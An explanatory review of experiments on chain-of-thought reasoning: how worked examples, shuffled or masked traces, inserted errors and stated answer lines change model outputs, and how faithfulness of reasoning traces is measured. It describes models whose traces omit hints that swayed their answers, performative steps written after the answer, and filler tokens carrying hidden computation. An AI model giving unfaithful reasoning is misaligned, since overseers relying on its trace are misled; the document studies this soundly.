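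### The examples and the model's own reasoning

If examples mainly signal the task and the format, a rationale prompts the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, and an answer-only example prompts it to answer at once. Flan-PaLM fits this account best. It had trained on both arithmetic and factual questions with written reasoning, so it already had the skill. It scored 21.8% with answer-only examples and between 63.8% and 65.8% with any rationale, even one about a different problem.

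Examples that show only the answer can be worse than no examples. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark of Southeast Asian languages, such examples lowered scores on mathematics and science. The paper suggests that the examples restricted models to short, direct answers, whereas without them the models could reason in writing. On question answering and summarisation, where answer format matters more, examples helped most models.

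These experiments provide little evidence about whether a model's own reasoning trace matters. They corrupt the rationales in the worked examples, but not the new trace the model writes for the question it has to answer. A model could score high whether it depends completely on its own trace or ignores it. The rise from 15.4% to 39.5% with invalid examples suggests that writing a trace helped, since the steps in the examples were useless as instruction.

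Researchers can test a model's reasoning trace directly only by editing what the model wrote for the question at hand. Fine-tuning a model on wrong reasoning is a separate test because it changes the model itself.

### Do the early findings hold for newer models?

They hold only in part for labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on eight classification tasks. Eight correct examples raised its accuracy from 69.5% to 79.3%. Reversed labels lowered accuracy, but the model never adopted the reversed meanings, much like the small models of 2023. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model did adopt reversed sentiment labels, but it needed far more examples to do so than to take on a persona.

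*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) shows again why random labels are a weak test. Two small models with designs other than the transformer did only slightly better with correct labels than with random ones, but did much worse when every label was wrong.

Labels matter more when the examples closely resemble the test item. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models sort political texts into categories. Randomly chosen examples lowered the score in all 12 comparisons. Choosing the most similar labelled texts instead raised Mistral-7B's score on reports of political violence from 0.55 to 0.77 out of 1. On the two tasks with large gains, 74% to 93% of the improvement could be recovered without a language model, by taking the most common label among those similar texts. Changing the labels on the same texts also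 changed the models' answers. Here the examples supplied information about the answer as well as showing what the task was.

Many newer models no longer benefit from rationales in worked examples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, among others, on GSM8K and a harder set called MATH. The researchers told every model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. The models did best without examples once the researchers corrected a scoring error on GSM8K. The scoring program had taken the last number in each reply as the answer, which often went wrong when models used the box, and this had made examples seem helpful.

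With the corrected scoring, most of the newer models did no better with eight examples than with none. Longer rationales from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, made little difference. Blanking out half the tokens in the examples, or shuffling all the words, usually did not significantly hurt the performance of Qwen2.5 models. Older and weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, still gained from intact examples.

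The shuffling result shows only that Qwen2.5 could do without the examples. They gave it almost no benefit, so the intact score and the floor nearly coincide, and the share of the benefit retained after shuffling is meaningless. The similar result from 2022 means something different, because invalid rationales gave text-davinci-002 most of a 33-point benefit.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports that worked reasoning helps less as models with 7 to 8 billion parameters improve, and attributes the remaining gains to well-chosen examples. In *Absurd World* (2026), which changes the rules of familiar situations, reasoning models scored 100% without examples, and adding examples tended to lower scores. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) found that rewording examples can reduce performance even when the examples remain correct, especially in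 smaller models and on harder tasks.

Models can still need examples to act in an unfamiliar environment. On one task in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 89.1% with examples to 5.5% without them. Models trained to reason generally depended less on examples. When the gap is as large as GPT-4o's, corrupting the labels, format and reasoning separately could show which of them the model needs.

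## Reordering or stripping a finished reasoning trace

Researchers test whether a model needs its own reasoning by letting it write a full trace, stopping it before it answers, and replacing the trace with an edited version.

Chen and colleagues did this in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* with OLMo-3.1-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1. Each model read only its own traces. They used ten traces for each of the 30 AIME problems, 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, and 408 items from CodeElo, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. A CodeElo answer is a program, which counts as correct if it passes a fixed set of tests.

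### Forced and free answers

A model given a useless trace may ignore it and solve the problem from scratch. To see how often this happens, Chen and colleagues removed the whole trace. DeepSeek still solved 46.3% of the AIME problems when it could continue freely, because it could reason in its answer. When the researchers started its answer with "Thus, the answer is", it solved none. OLMo's score fell from 28.3% to zero with the same change.

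Forcing a model to answer immediately keeps it from making up for a damaged trace. When the trace was intact, forced and free answers scored nearly the same. The researchers therefore based their conclusions on forced answers.

Forcing an answer works best on AIME, where the answer is a single number that is hard to guess. On GPQA, the models scored between 36% and 47% without a reasoning trace, well above the 25% expected from guessing. On CodeElo, the researchers could only open a block of code, and the model still had to write a whole program, so it could work out the solution as it wrote.

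### Shuffling lines, words and tokens

The table gives accuracy with forced answers. The percentages in parentheses are retained shares, calculated using the no-trace score as the floor. The last column shows results for traces resampled by word frequency.

| Benchmark and model | Intact | No trace | Lines shuffled | Words shuffled | Tokens shuffled | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, OLMo | 78.0 | 0.0 | 78.0 (100%) | 77.7 (100%) | 1.3 | 0.0 |
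| AIME, GPT-OSS | 91.3 | 4.0 | 90.9 (100%) | 62.2 (67%) | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| AIME, DeepSeek | 88.7 | 0.0 | 89.7 (101%) | 89.7 (101%) | 16.3 | 2.7 |
| GPQA, OLMo | 58.1 | 35.9 | 55.6 (89%) | 48.0 (55%) | 26.8 | 22.2 |
| GPQA, GPT-OSS | 71.2 | 44.4 | 71.2 (100%) | 55.6 (42%) | 44.4 | 38.9 |
| GPQA, DeepSeek | 78.8 | 47.0 | 78.8 (100%) | 69.7 (71%) | 56.1 | 47.5 |
| CodeElo, OLMo | 55.9 | 7.6 | 46.3 (80%) | 0.3 (below 0) | 12.8 | 14.8 |
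| CodeElo, GPT-OSS | 50.3 | 21.8 | 43.4 (76%) | 31.1 (33%) | 27.5 | 21.3 |
| CodeElo, DeepSeek | 63.5 | 0.0 | 61.0 (96%) | 27.2 (43%) | 20.8 | 20.6 |

Chen and colleagues report that shuffling lines lowered scores by less than 0.5 points across all models and all three benchmarks, but their results support this in only five of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. On CodeElo, OLMo lost 9.6 points, GPT-OSS 6.9 and DeepSeek 2.5, and OLMo also lost 2.5 points on GPQA. The standard errors are up to 2.5 points for each CodeElo score and 3.6 for each GPQA score, so the two 2.5-point losses could easily be noise. The GPT-OSS loss is borderline, and OLMo's loss on CodeElo is probably real.

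The differences between tasks are even larger when words are shuffled. OLMo kept nearly all of the trace's benefit on AIME, about half on GPQA and none on CodeElo, where it did worse with the shuffled trace than with no trace. An AIME answer is a single number, which a word shuffle leaves intact, but a program depends on the order of its many parts, which the shuffle destroys.

Larger models may handle shuffled traces better. When the researchers shuffled words only within each line, OLMo still scored only 3.9% on CodeElo, but DeepSeek scored 65.7%, slightly higher than with the intact trace. DeepSeek may have recovered the original word order, or it may have needed only the trace's rough content to write the program.

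The contrast between shuffled words and shuffled tokens on AIME may partly come from how words are defined. If a program splits text at spaces, as is common, "21+49" counts as one word. Shuffling the words of a mathematical trace can therefore leave many small calculations intact, while shuffling its tokens breaks them up.

The random-word scores on AIME are harder to explain. Words drawn at random from a trace should include most of the numbers it repeats, yet OLMo scored 0% with random words and 78% with shuffled words. Perhaps the researchers drew the random words from many traces at once, which would remove most of what was specific to each problem. The comparison would then show only that the models need words from the right trace, a weaker finding than it first seems.

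DeepSeek's floor on CodeElo also looks suspicious. It scored 0% without a trace but 20.6% with random words, which could hardly have helped it write a program. The prompt without a trace may have caused some other kind of failure. With the random-word score as the floor, the retained share for shuffled words falls from 43% to 15%.

Chen and colleagues also tested a version of OLMo that had only been pretrained. It scored 78.3% on AIME with shuffled words, so they conclude that tolerance of shuffling comes from pretraining rather than from later reasoning training. But on CodeElo, with the words shuffled within each line, the pretrained version scored 35.0% and the finished model 3.9%, so later training may have made the model less tolerant of shuffling in that test.

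### Hiding the words, the digits or the answer

To find out which parts of a trace matter, the researchers replaced selected characters with black squares. They ran this test only with GPT-OSS on AIME problems, and combined the masking with shuffling the lines and removing the question.

| Hidden in the trace | No other change | Lines shuffled | Question removed | Question removed and lines shuffled |
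|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.3 | 90.9 | 89.3 | 91.3 |
| All letters | 96.0 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 54.0 |
| The correct answer | 73.3 | 71.3 | 63.7 | 65.7 |
| All letters and the correct answer | 68.1 | 51.8 | 18.8 | 3.6 |
| All digits | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Hiding every letter did not lower the score. It rose by 4.7 points, though with only 30 different problems, the rise may not be reliable. Hiding every digit reduced the score to zero. This also hid the answer, since AIME answers are numbers, but the missing answer can't fully explain the drop, because the model still scored 73.3% when only the answer was missing. It must have used the other numbers to recover the answer.

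Recovering a missing answer may take very little reasoning. One of the published traces solves a problem about number bases and reaches the line "Thus the required sum is 21+49 = 70". With 70 hidden, the model only has to add two numbers. A score of 73% therefore does not show that the model followed the argument that led to 21 and 49.

Chen and colleagues conclude that it matters which symbols are present, not where they appear. The top row fits this conclusion, since the model answered correctly 91.3% of the time from shuffled lines without seeing the question. But order did matter in the rows where less information was left. Shuffling the lines lowered accuracy by 16 points when both the letters and the answer were hidden. It lowered accuracy by 39 points when the question was removed and the letters were hidden, even though the answer was still visible. The model was presumably less able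 to pick out the answer from the other numbers without words or position to identify it.

Deleting letters instead of masking them gave a similar result. The score was 90.0% with the remaining text in order and 83.3% with its lines shuffled, but only 37.3% with its words shuffled.

#### False answers

The researchers also inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." into the traces, up to three times as often as the true answer appeared. The score stayed at 91.3% when the rest of the trace was intact, and fell from 90.9% to 86.3% when its lines were shuffled. The model evidently does not just choose the answer that appears most often.

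The test is fairly easy, however, because the false answer was 123 for every problem and was unrelated to the calculations around it. Using a subtotal from the trace as the false answer would make the test harder.

### Reading an answer and producing one

The model wrote the steps in order and solved the problem before anyone shuffled the trace. The finished text usually contains the result. In the trace about number bases, for example, the answer, 70, appears seven times. These experiments therefore measure what a model needs to read an answer from a trace. They can't show whether the model had to write the steps in that order to find the answer.

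Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only this reading stage, but they suggest that models might be able to generate reasoning steps in parallel. Supporting that suggestion would require evidence about the earlier stage, when the model writes the steps.

Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, shows how simple the reading stage can be in small models. Liu took school mathematics problems that the models had solved and changed every number in the reasoning traces except the correct answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B still answered 100% of the problems correctly, and Llama-3.2-1B answered 99%. When Liu changed the correct answer as well, their accuracy fell to 8% and 12%.

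Copying the final answer from the trace also explains much of the tolerance to shuffling. Three small models kept between 68% and 87% of the benefit of a trace when Liu shuffled its steps. When Liu left the step containing the answer at the end and shuffled only the others, Qwen and Llama recovered 99% and 93% of the benefit they had lost. On logic puzzles with letters as answers, where there was no final number to copy, shuffling left the two models with only 44% and 21% of their above-chance accuracy.

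Larger models copy less blindly. The small Qwen and Llama models repeated a wrong number placed at the end between 87% and 95% of the time, whereas versions with 7 and 8 billion parameters did so at most 32% of the time. This is consistent with the much larger GPT-OSS ignoring "123". (A stated answer also complicates tests that insert errors into reasoning, as *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) points out.)

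Wang and Wei shuffled the words and sentences of finished traces on multiple-choice questions. They also removed every sentence that declared an answer, which made little or no difference to accuracy, so copying a stated answer can't fully explain their results. When they cut more and more from the end of the traces, accuracy fell steadily instead of dropping suddenly once the conclusion was gone. A trace about a multiple-choice question may favour one option throughout, so a model can pick up the answer from many places.

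In one of their set-ups, shuffling a trace's sentences preserved 98% of its benefit, both on those questions and on difficult mathematics problems. Shuffling its words preserved 57% on the questions and 41% on the mathematics. The models also needed longer runs of intact words to understand a shuffled question than to use a shuffled trace. A trace already contains results that the model would have to work out from the question.

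A more direct way to study production is to change when the model must answer. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write the answer before the reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary next-word model, lost up to 67% of its accuracy, because it had not yet written the reasoning when it chose its answer.

They also tested LLaDA, a *diffusion* language model, which starts with a blank text and fills in words anywhere over many rounds. Its accuracy fell by at most 14%. It filled in the words it was most confident about first, so it settled on harder answers later, after an average of 10 rounds for sums of the form *X* + *Y* + *Z* and 63 rounds for (*X* + *Y*) × *Z*. The answer's position mattered little because the model could still work on the reasoning before settling on the answer. A model that generates text in parallel may therefore still need to do some steps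 before others.

### Reordering a problem's premises

Researchers can also reorder the information a model starts from. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) wrote logic problems from facts such as "Alice is duve" and rules such as "If duve, then dax". The conclusion follows regardless of the order of the rules. The models had to write out a proof, and an answer counted as correct only if every step was valid.

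The next table covers problems that needed 12 rules and had no irrelevant ones. It also gives results for R-GSM, a set of 220 school mathematics problems, each with its sentences in the original order and in a new order.

| Model | Rules in proof order | Order unrelated to the proof | Reverse order | R-GSM, original | R-GSM, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 82.0% | 84.0% | 94.1% | 85.0% |
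| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 65.5% | 57.5% | 86.4% | 79.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 67.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 80.5% | 69.1% |

The models tended to apply the rules in the order they appeared. If a rule was not yet usable, they often invented the fact it needed. PaLM did this in 8.5% of problems when the rules were in proof order and in 30% when they were reversed. When the rules are not in proof order, a model has to search the list for the next rule instead of applying each one as it reads.

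In one math problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, spends half of the remaining bills, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills. The reordered version mentions only afterwards that he lost 10 bills on his way home from the bank. He lost them before he spent anything, so the correct answer is 240 bills, but one model subtracted the 10 bills last and answered 290. A person might make the same mistake, because by that point "10 bills" seems to mean $5 bills.

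The R-GSM results probably exaggerate the effect of a typical reordering, because the researchers searched for orders that made a model fail, then kept those that preserved the answer. The logic problems are better evidence, since a program generated their orders without regard to how the models performed.

These results suggest that order matters when a model has to work out a solution, even if it matters little when the model is given one. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks differ and the models in the premise experiments are more than two years old. Newer tests of premise order have given mixed results.

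In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave models premises such as "Amy is in front of Bob", which described a line of up to 1,024 people, and asked about the two people at the ends. Reshuffling the premises changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Rewording them, for example as "Bob is behind Amy", lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5.

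But the original premises were already in random order, so this compares one random order with another and can't show whether proof order helps. A model can also answer the questions without following the chain, because each person at an end appears in only one premise, and that premise is enough to tell whether the person is first or last.

By contrast, *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) found that the order of the conditions affected reasoning models on every type of puzzle tested. Shuffling helped on one type, possibly because related conditions had misled the models when placed next to each other.

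Models that can't write out their steps may depend on order even more. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) describes models trained to answer arithmetic problems directly. They learned the task almost perfectly when the premises always came in the same order, but solved only about 40% of five-step problems when the order varied.

A model can also represent the order of its input without that order changing its answer. In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) gave 16 small models lists of rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2 and asked for results such as G(F(3)). Each of 100 problems appeared in 50 orders. For each order, Tao averaged the models' internal representations over all the problems, then compared the distances between these averages with the variation between problems in the same order.

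The more accurate models tended to distinguish the orders more clearly, even though the answer is the same for every order. The correlations ranged from 0.62 to 0.86 in three versions of the task. The weakest was no longer statistically significant after Tao accounted for model size, and none of them shows that tracking order improves accuracy. They do show that a model can register the order and still give the same answer when the order changes.

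## Inserting errors to test whether a reasoning trace is faithful

Shuffling a finished trace tests whether the model's answer depends on the order of the steps. Researchers can test whether it depends on their content by inserting a mistake while keeping the trace readable. An answer that follows the mistake suggests that the trace influenced it, while an unchanged answer suggests that the model may have reached it some other way. Neither result is conclusive on its own, partly because most traces contain the final answer as well as the steps leading to it.

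### The four tests

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced four tests that many later studies adapt. They had a chatbot with 175 billion parameters write 100 traces for each question in eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The traces averaged four sentences.

The first test, early answering, cuts the trace short. The researchers keep none of its sentences, then one, then two, and so on, and ask the model for an answer each time. If the answer stops changing after the first sentence, the model probably didn't need the others.

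In the second test, another model rewrites one sentence of the trace to include a mistake. The original model then continues the trace from that point and answers. In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model originally multiplied the two figures and got the correct answer, 7.2%. When the second figure was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

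In the third test, another model paraphrases the beginning of the trace without seeing the question, and the original model finishes the trace. This checks whether the exact wording encodes information that a human reader would miss. The researchers paraphrased only the beginning because the last sentences of a trace usually reveal the answer.

The fourth test replaces the whole trace with a string of dots. A model does some computation for every token it reads. If a trace helped only by giving the model more tokens to process, the dots would help too.

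An unchanged answer counts against faithfulness in the first two tests but is reassuring in the third. In the fourth, the worrying result is a rise in accuracy.

Lanham and colleagues summarised early answering with a score called the area over the curve. Let *m*ₙ(*x*) be how often the model gives its final answer when it sees only a fraction *x* of a trace of *n* sentences, and let *w*ₙ be the share of traces that have *n* sentences. The score is

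AOC = Σₙ *w*ₙ (1 − ∫₀¹ *m*ₙ(*x*) d*x*).

The score is zero if cutting the trace never changes the answer. Suppose every trace has four sentences, and the model gives the same answer as it does with the full trace 40% of the time with no sentences, 55% with one, 70% with two, 90% with three and 100% with all four (invented figures). The score is then about 0.29. The mistake test uses the same kind of score, with *x* as the fraction of the trace before the mistake.

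### Results by task and model size

| Benchmark | Early-answering score | Mistake score | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (broad exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
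| TruthfulQA (questions that invite misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% of the time on the three science benchmarks. Lanham and colleagues conclude that models' answers depend heavily on their reasoning for some tasks and depend little on it for others.

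The scores largely track how hard each benchmark is without a trace. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time before it wrote anything, which left few answers for a trace to change. A high score also does not mean that the trace helped. On LogiQA, traces changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point.

The researchers also compared models of different sizes, using only how often their answers differed with and without a trace. On seven of the eight benchmarks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. Larger models also changed their answers less often when adding 2 to 16 numbers, and models of every size changed their answers less often on easier sums. The researchers conclude that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks. But a larger model can answer more questions without a trace, so adding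 one is less likely to change its answer. Separating the two explanations would require comparing models on questions they answer equally well without a trace.

Paraphrasing these traces barely changed accuracy, so their benefit did not depend on their exact wording. Filler never raised accuracy, and long strings of it slightly lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA.

The filler result applies only to a model that has not been trained to use filler, and researchers have since trained models to do so. *The Last Word Often Wins* reports that Pfau and colleagues showed filler tokens can serve as hidden steps of computation, and that Goyal and colleagues showed models can learn to use special "pause" tokens in a similar way. A model can therefore do useful computation over tokens that are meaningless to a reader. If it can do this with dots, it could in principle do it with ordinary sentences,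 and a readable trace would then omit part of the computation.

### When the trace contains the answer

In *The Last Word Often Wins* (May 2026), Gabriel Garcia showed that a stated answer can distort the results of error tests. Garcia took GSM8K reference solutions, which end with a line such as "The answer is 24", and divided each into thirds. To corrupt a third, Garcia swapped plus for minus, increased numbers by one, and made similar changes to the wording. Garcia then gave the model the altered solution and had it answer the problem.

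Corrupting the last third lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 97% to 21%, a loss of 76 points. Corrupting the first or middle third did no harm. One might conclude that the last steps matter most. But when Garcia removed the answer line and kept the reasoning, corrupting the last third cost only 4 points (from 96% to 92%), and the largest loss, 6 points, came from the middle. (The paper gives the number of problems behind the 76-point figure as 100 in one place and 300 in another.)

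Garcia then varied the steps and the answer line separately.

| Steps | Answer line | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

The answer line has a larger effect than the reasoning. Garcia puts the reasoning's effect on the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy at about one point, but that holds only when the answer line is correct. When the answer line was wrong, correct reasoning steps raised accuracy by 31 points, so the model did not ignore them.

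The next table shows what happened in more models when correct steps led up to a wrong answer line.

| Model | Accuracy, correct answer line | Accuracy, wrong answer line | Gave the wrong stated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97% | 28% | 63% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 33% | 0% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 2% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 99% | 2% | 98% |
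| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 27% | 73% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 85% | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 52% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96% | 94% | 1% |

Most models with 3 to 8 billion parameters followed the wrong line more than half the time, while the largest almost never did. The rows are not strictly comparable, because some used a more forceful final line. The 100% for Qwen2.5-7B includes answers that had the right digits but a stray minus sign, and only 30% matched exactly. When the Qwen2.5 models were all tested with the ordinary wording, they followed the wrong line 59% of the time at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion.

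The position of the wrong answer also matters. When Garcia moved it from the end of the solution to a header above the question, Qwen2.5-7B followed it 2% of the time instead of 59%. The effect also occurs in solutions the model wrote itself, with Qwen2.5-3B following a wrong last line in its own traces 69% of the time.

Writing out the steps still helped at least one of the small models, Qwen2.5-3B, find the answer. When Garcia stopped it partway through its reasoning and asked for an answer, it was right on 2% of problems after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% after the full trace. But once the trace contained an answer, the model tended to repeat it.

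The results for large models agree with the earlier finding that GPT-OSS-120B ignored the inserted sentence "Thus answer: 123." That test was easier because the true answer was still in the trace, whereas Garcia replaced it. Liu's 7- and 8-billion-parameter models repeated a wrong final number much less often than most of Garcia's models of that size, so size is not the only factor. The wording of the trace and the prompt probably matter too.

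#### Three controls

Garcia proposes three controls for any study that corrupts reasoning traces. The first is a floor condition without the trace, to check that the model needs it.

The second is to record where the trace states its answer. If the answer always comes at the end, researchers should repeat the test without that line and see whether the pattern changes.

The third is to corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately. Garcia wrote 60 problems whose solutions set out the key quantities first and never restated the answer. Corrupting the first third of these solutions lowered Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the last third lowered it only to 70%. On GSM8K, the same model had been sensitive only to corruption in the last third.

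Removing the answer line can itself cause errors. Garcia first replaced it with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Qwen2.5-7B then put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers. A more neutral replacement fixed most of the sign errors, but the model's accuracy on uncorrupted solutions still fell from 61% to 27%.

Garcia presents part of this work as a repeat of a GSM8K test by Lanham and colleagues, but their eight benchmarks did not include GSM8K. In their mistake test, the model rewrites everything after the mistake, including the answer line, so the objection applies mainly to studies that leave the rest of the trace in place.

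### Replacing single steps

Some reasoning steps may add nothing, even without an answer line. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for such steps in nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. After each step, they converted the model's internal state into probabilities for the next word and recorded the probability of the correct answer. They flagged steps where this probability hardly changed and did not match what the text indicated about whether the model had reached the answer. They interpret most of these steps as text written after the answer was settled.

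To test this, they replaced one flagged step in each of 1,733 traces with text of the same length from a flagged step in another trace. Final accuracy changed by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Making the same replacement one or two steps away from the flagged step lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, and making it at a random unflagged step lowered accuracy by 2.1. The researchers conclude that the model ignores the flagged steps.

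The effect varied by task. Replacing flagged steps lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA, a logic benchmark where each step depends closely on the others, but raised it by 9.7 points on a benchmark about tracking shuffled objects. Opposite effects of that size can nearly cancel out in an average, so the overall result does not show that flagged steps are inert on every task. Replacing a neighbouring step lowered accuracy by only 2 points, which suggests that most single steps in these traces are expendable once the trace is complete.

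### What an unchanged answer can mean

If a model's answer stays the same after an error is inserted into its trace, the model may have ignored the trace, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it. Suppose a trace contains "14 + 20 = 34" and a researcher changes 34 to 44. If the model continues with "wait, that should be 34" and gets the original answer, it has read the altered step.

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, ran into this when they replaced steps with irrelevant facts from the same subject area. They measured influence as

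log *p*(*a* | *q*, *r*) − log *p*(*a* | *q*, *r*′),

where *a* is the original answer, *q* the question, *r* the original trace and *r*′ the altered one. Traces that scored below 0.5 typically ignored the inserted fact or corrected themselves. The score is low in both cases, although only the first suggests that the model wasn't using its reasoning.

Redundancy has the same effect, because many traces repeat intermediate results and changing one copy leaves the others available. The edit may also be too weak. Lanham and colleagues estimated that at least 80% of their generated mistakes were plausible, so up to 20% may not have tested anything.

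The simplest explanation is that the model already knows the answer. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) varied how well models knew the answers by asking the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages. Models are trained on far more English than Yoruba, so they should recall facts more easily in English. The researchers replaced one word of each trace with its opposite. On questions about factual subjects such as medicine and world religions, this shifted the probability of the original answer in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba.

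On mathematics and logic, where recall helps less, reliance on the trace did not rise consistently as languages became scarcer. The four models produced usable output for 97% of questions in English but only 35% in Yoruba, so the two sets of answers may differ in other ways. For a fairer comparison, Resck and colleagues looked only at questions that a model answered validly in both languages. On factual subjects, the altered word changed the answer only in Yoruba 80 times and only in English 9 times. On mathematics and logic, the counts were 73 and 40.

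Recall doesn't fully explain the results. A model relied more on the trace in languages where it was less confident, but within a language, it relied on the trace no more for its less confident answers than for the others.

### What a changed answer can mean

If corrupting a trace changes the answer, the trace had some influence, but it may still explain poorly how the model reached its answer. A small model that repeats "The answer is 25" from the last line is influenced by its trace, but the steps above that line explain little about its answer. An irrelevant fact in the middle of a calculation can also confuse a model, and the *LIFT* score would count the resulting error as evidence of faithfulness.

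*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) divides faithfulness into three properties. A trace is *sufficient* if someone who has only the trace can predict the answer. It is *complete* if the prompt adds no information about the answer once the trace is known, or *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0, where *P* is the prompt, *A* the answer and *C* the trace. It is *necessary* if changing it changes the answer.

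Inserting errors into a reasoning trace tests only whether the trace is necessary for the model's answer. A necessary trace can still leave out something important, such as a hint in the prompt that influenced the reasoning. A trace can also be sufficient to reach the answer without being necessary, if the model had already recalled the answer.

### How far the measures agree

Measures agree most when they are variations on one test. Resck and colleagues scored each edit by the drop in the answer's probability, the drop in its log probability, and whether the answer changed. Every pair of scores had a correlation of at least 0.67. The early-answering and mistake tests of Lanham and colleagues also ranked their eight benchmarks almost identically.

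Small changes in procedure can greatly affect the results, though. Swaroop and colleagues replaced steps in a Mistral-7B model's traces on school mathematics problems. The original answer became about 3 times less likely when the model rewrote the later steps, 8 times less likely when those steps stayed fixed, and 18 times less likely when the researchers deleted the step and everything after it. A model that can rewrite the later steps has a chance to recover from the change. In two Qwen models, however, rewriting the later steps usually had a slightly larger effect than keeping them fixed.

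Different tests of faithfulness often give conflicting results. Another common test adds a hint to the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model switches to the hinted answer and its trace doesn't mention the hint, the trace counts as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran this test on three small models. In each setting, at least 80% of the traces failed, and the researchers then gave the failed traces two more tests.

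One was a filler test, in which a trace passes if replacing it with "..." changes the answer. In many settings, more than 20% of the traces that had already failed passed this test, and in one setting 60% did. The other test modifies the model so that it forgets the content of one reasoning step, then checks whether its direct answer changes. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces this test could assess passed it. Gemma-3-4B did better on the filler test and worse on the forgetting test.

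The last two tests are unlikely to agree about an individual trace. The forgetting test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without its trace, and in those cases replacing the trace with dots will usually leave the answer unchanged. The dots test checks whether the text of the trace influences the answer, while the forgetting test checks for knowledge stored in the model that the text happens to describe.

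Jia, Benton and Easley tested Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek model on questions with hints. When a hint changed the answer, Qwen acknowledged its influence in 89% of traces and the DeepSeek model in 54%, as judged by four other language models. The researchers then blocked each model's access to its trace and measured how much its answer probabilities shifted. The shift was smaller for Qwen, so this measure ranked Qwen as less faithful even though it acknowledged hints more often. The researchers see this as a flaw in the measure, but it may also be that Qwen acknowledges hints more often while the DeepSeek model depends more on its trace.

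Measures based on a model's internal states also do not establish whether a trace is faithful. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identified features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. Removing these shared features lowered the probability of the answer, but the amount of overlap barely predicted the size of the effect. The effect was large in 54% of cases with above-average overlap, compared with 50% of all cases. Some of the features that affected the answer's probability corresponded to nothing in the written trace.

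### Can a trace be faithful without mentioning every cue?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a reasoning trace can omit a hint and still be faithful. A model's answer comes from a huge number of small computations, and any readable account has to leave most of them out. They regard such a trace as incomplete, which is a different fault from misdescribing the reasoning.

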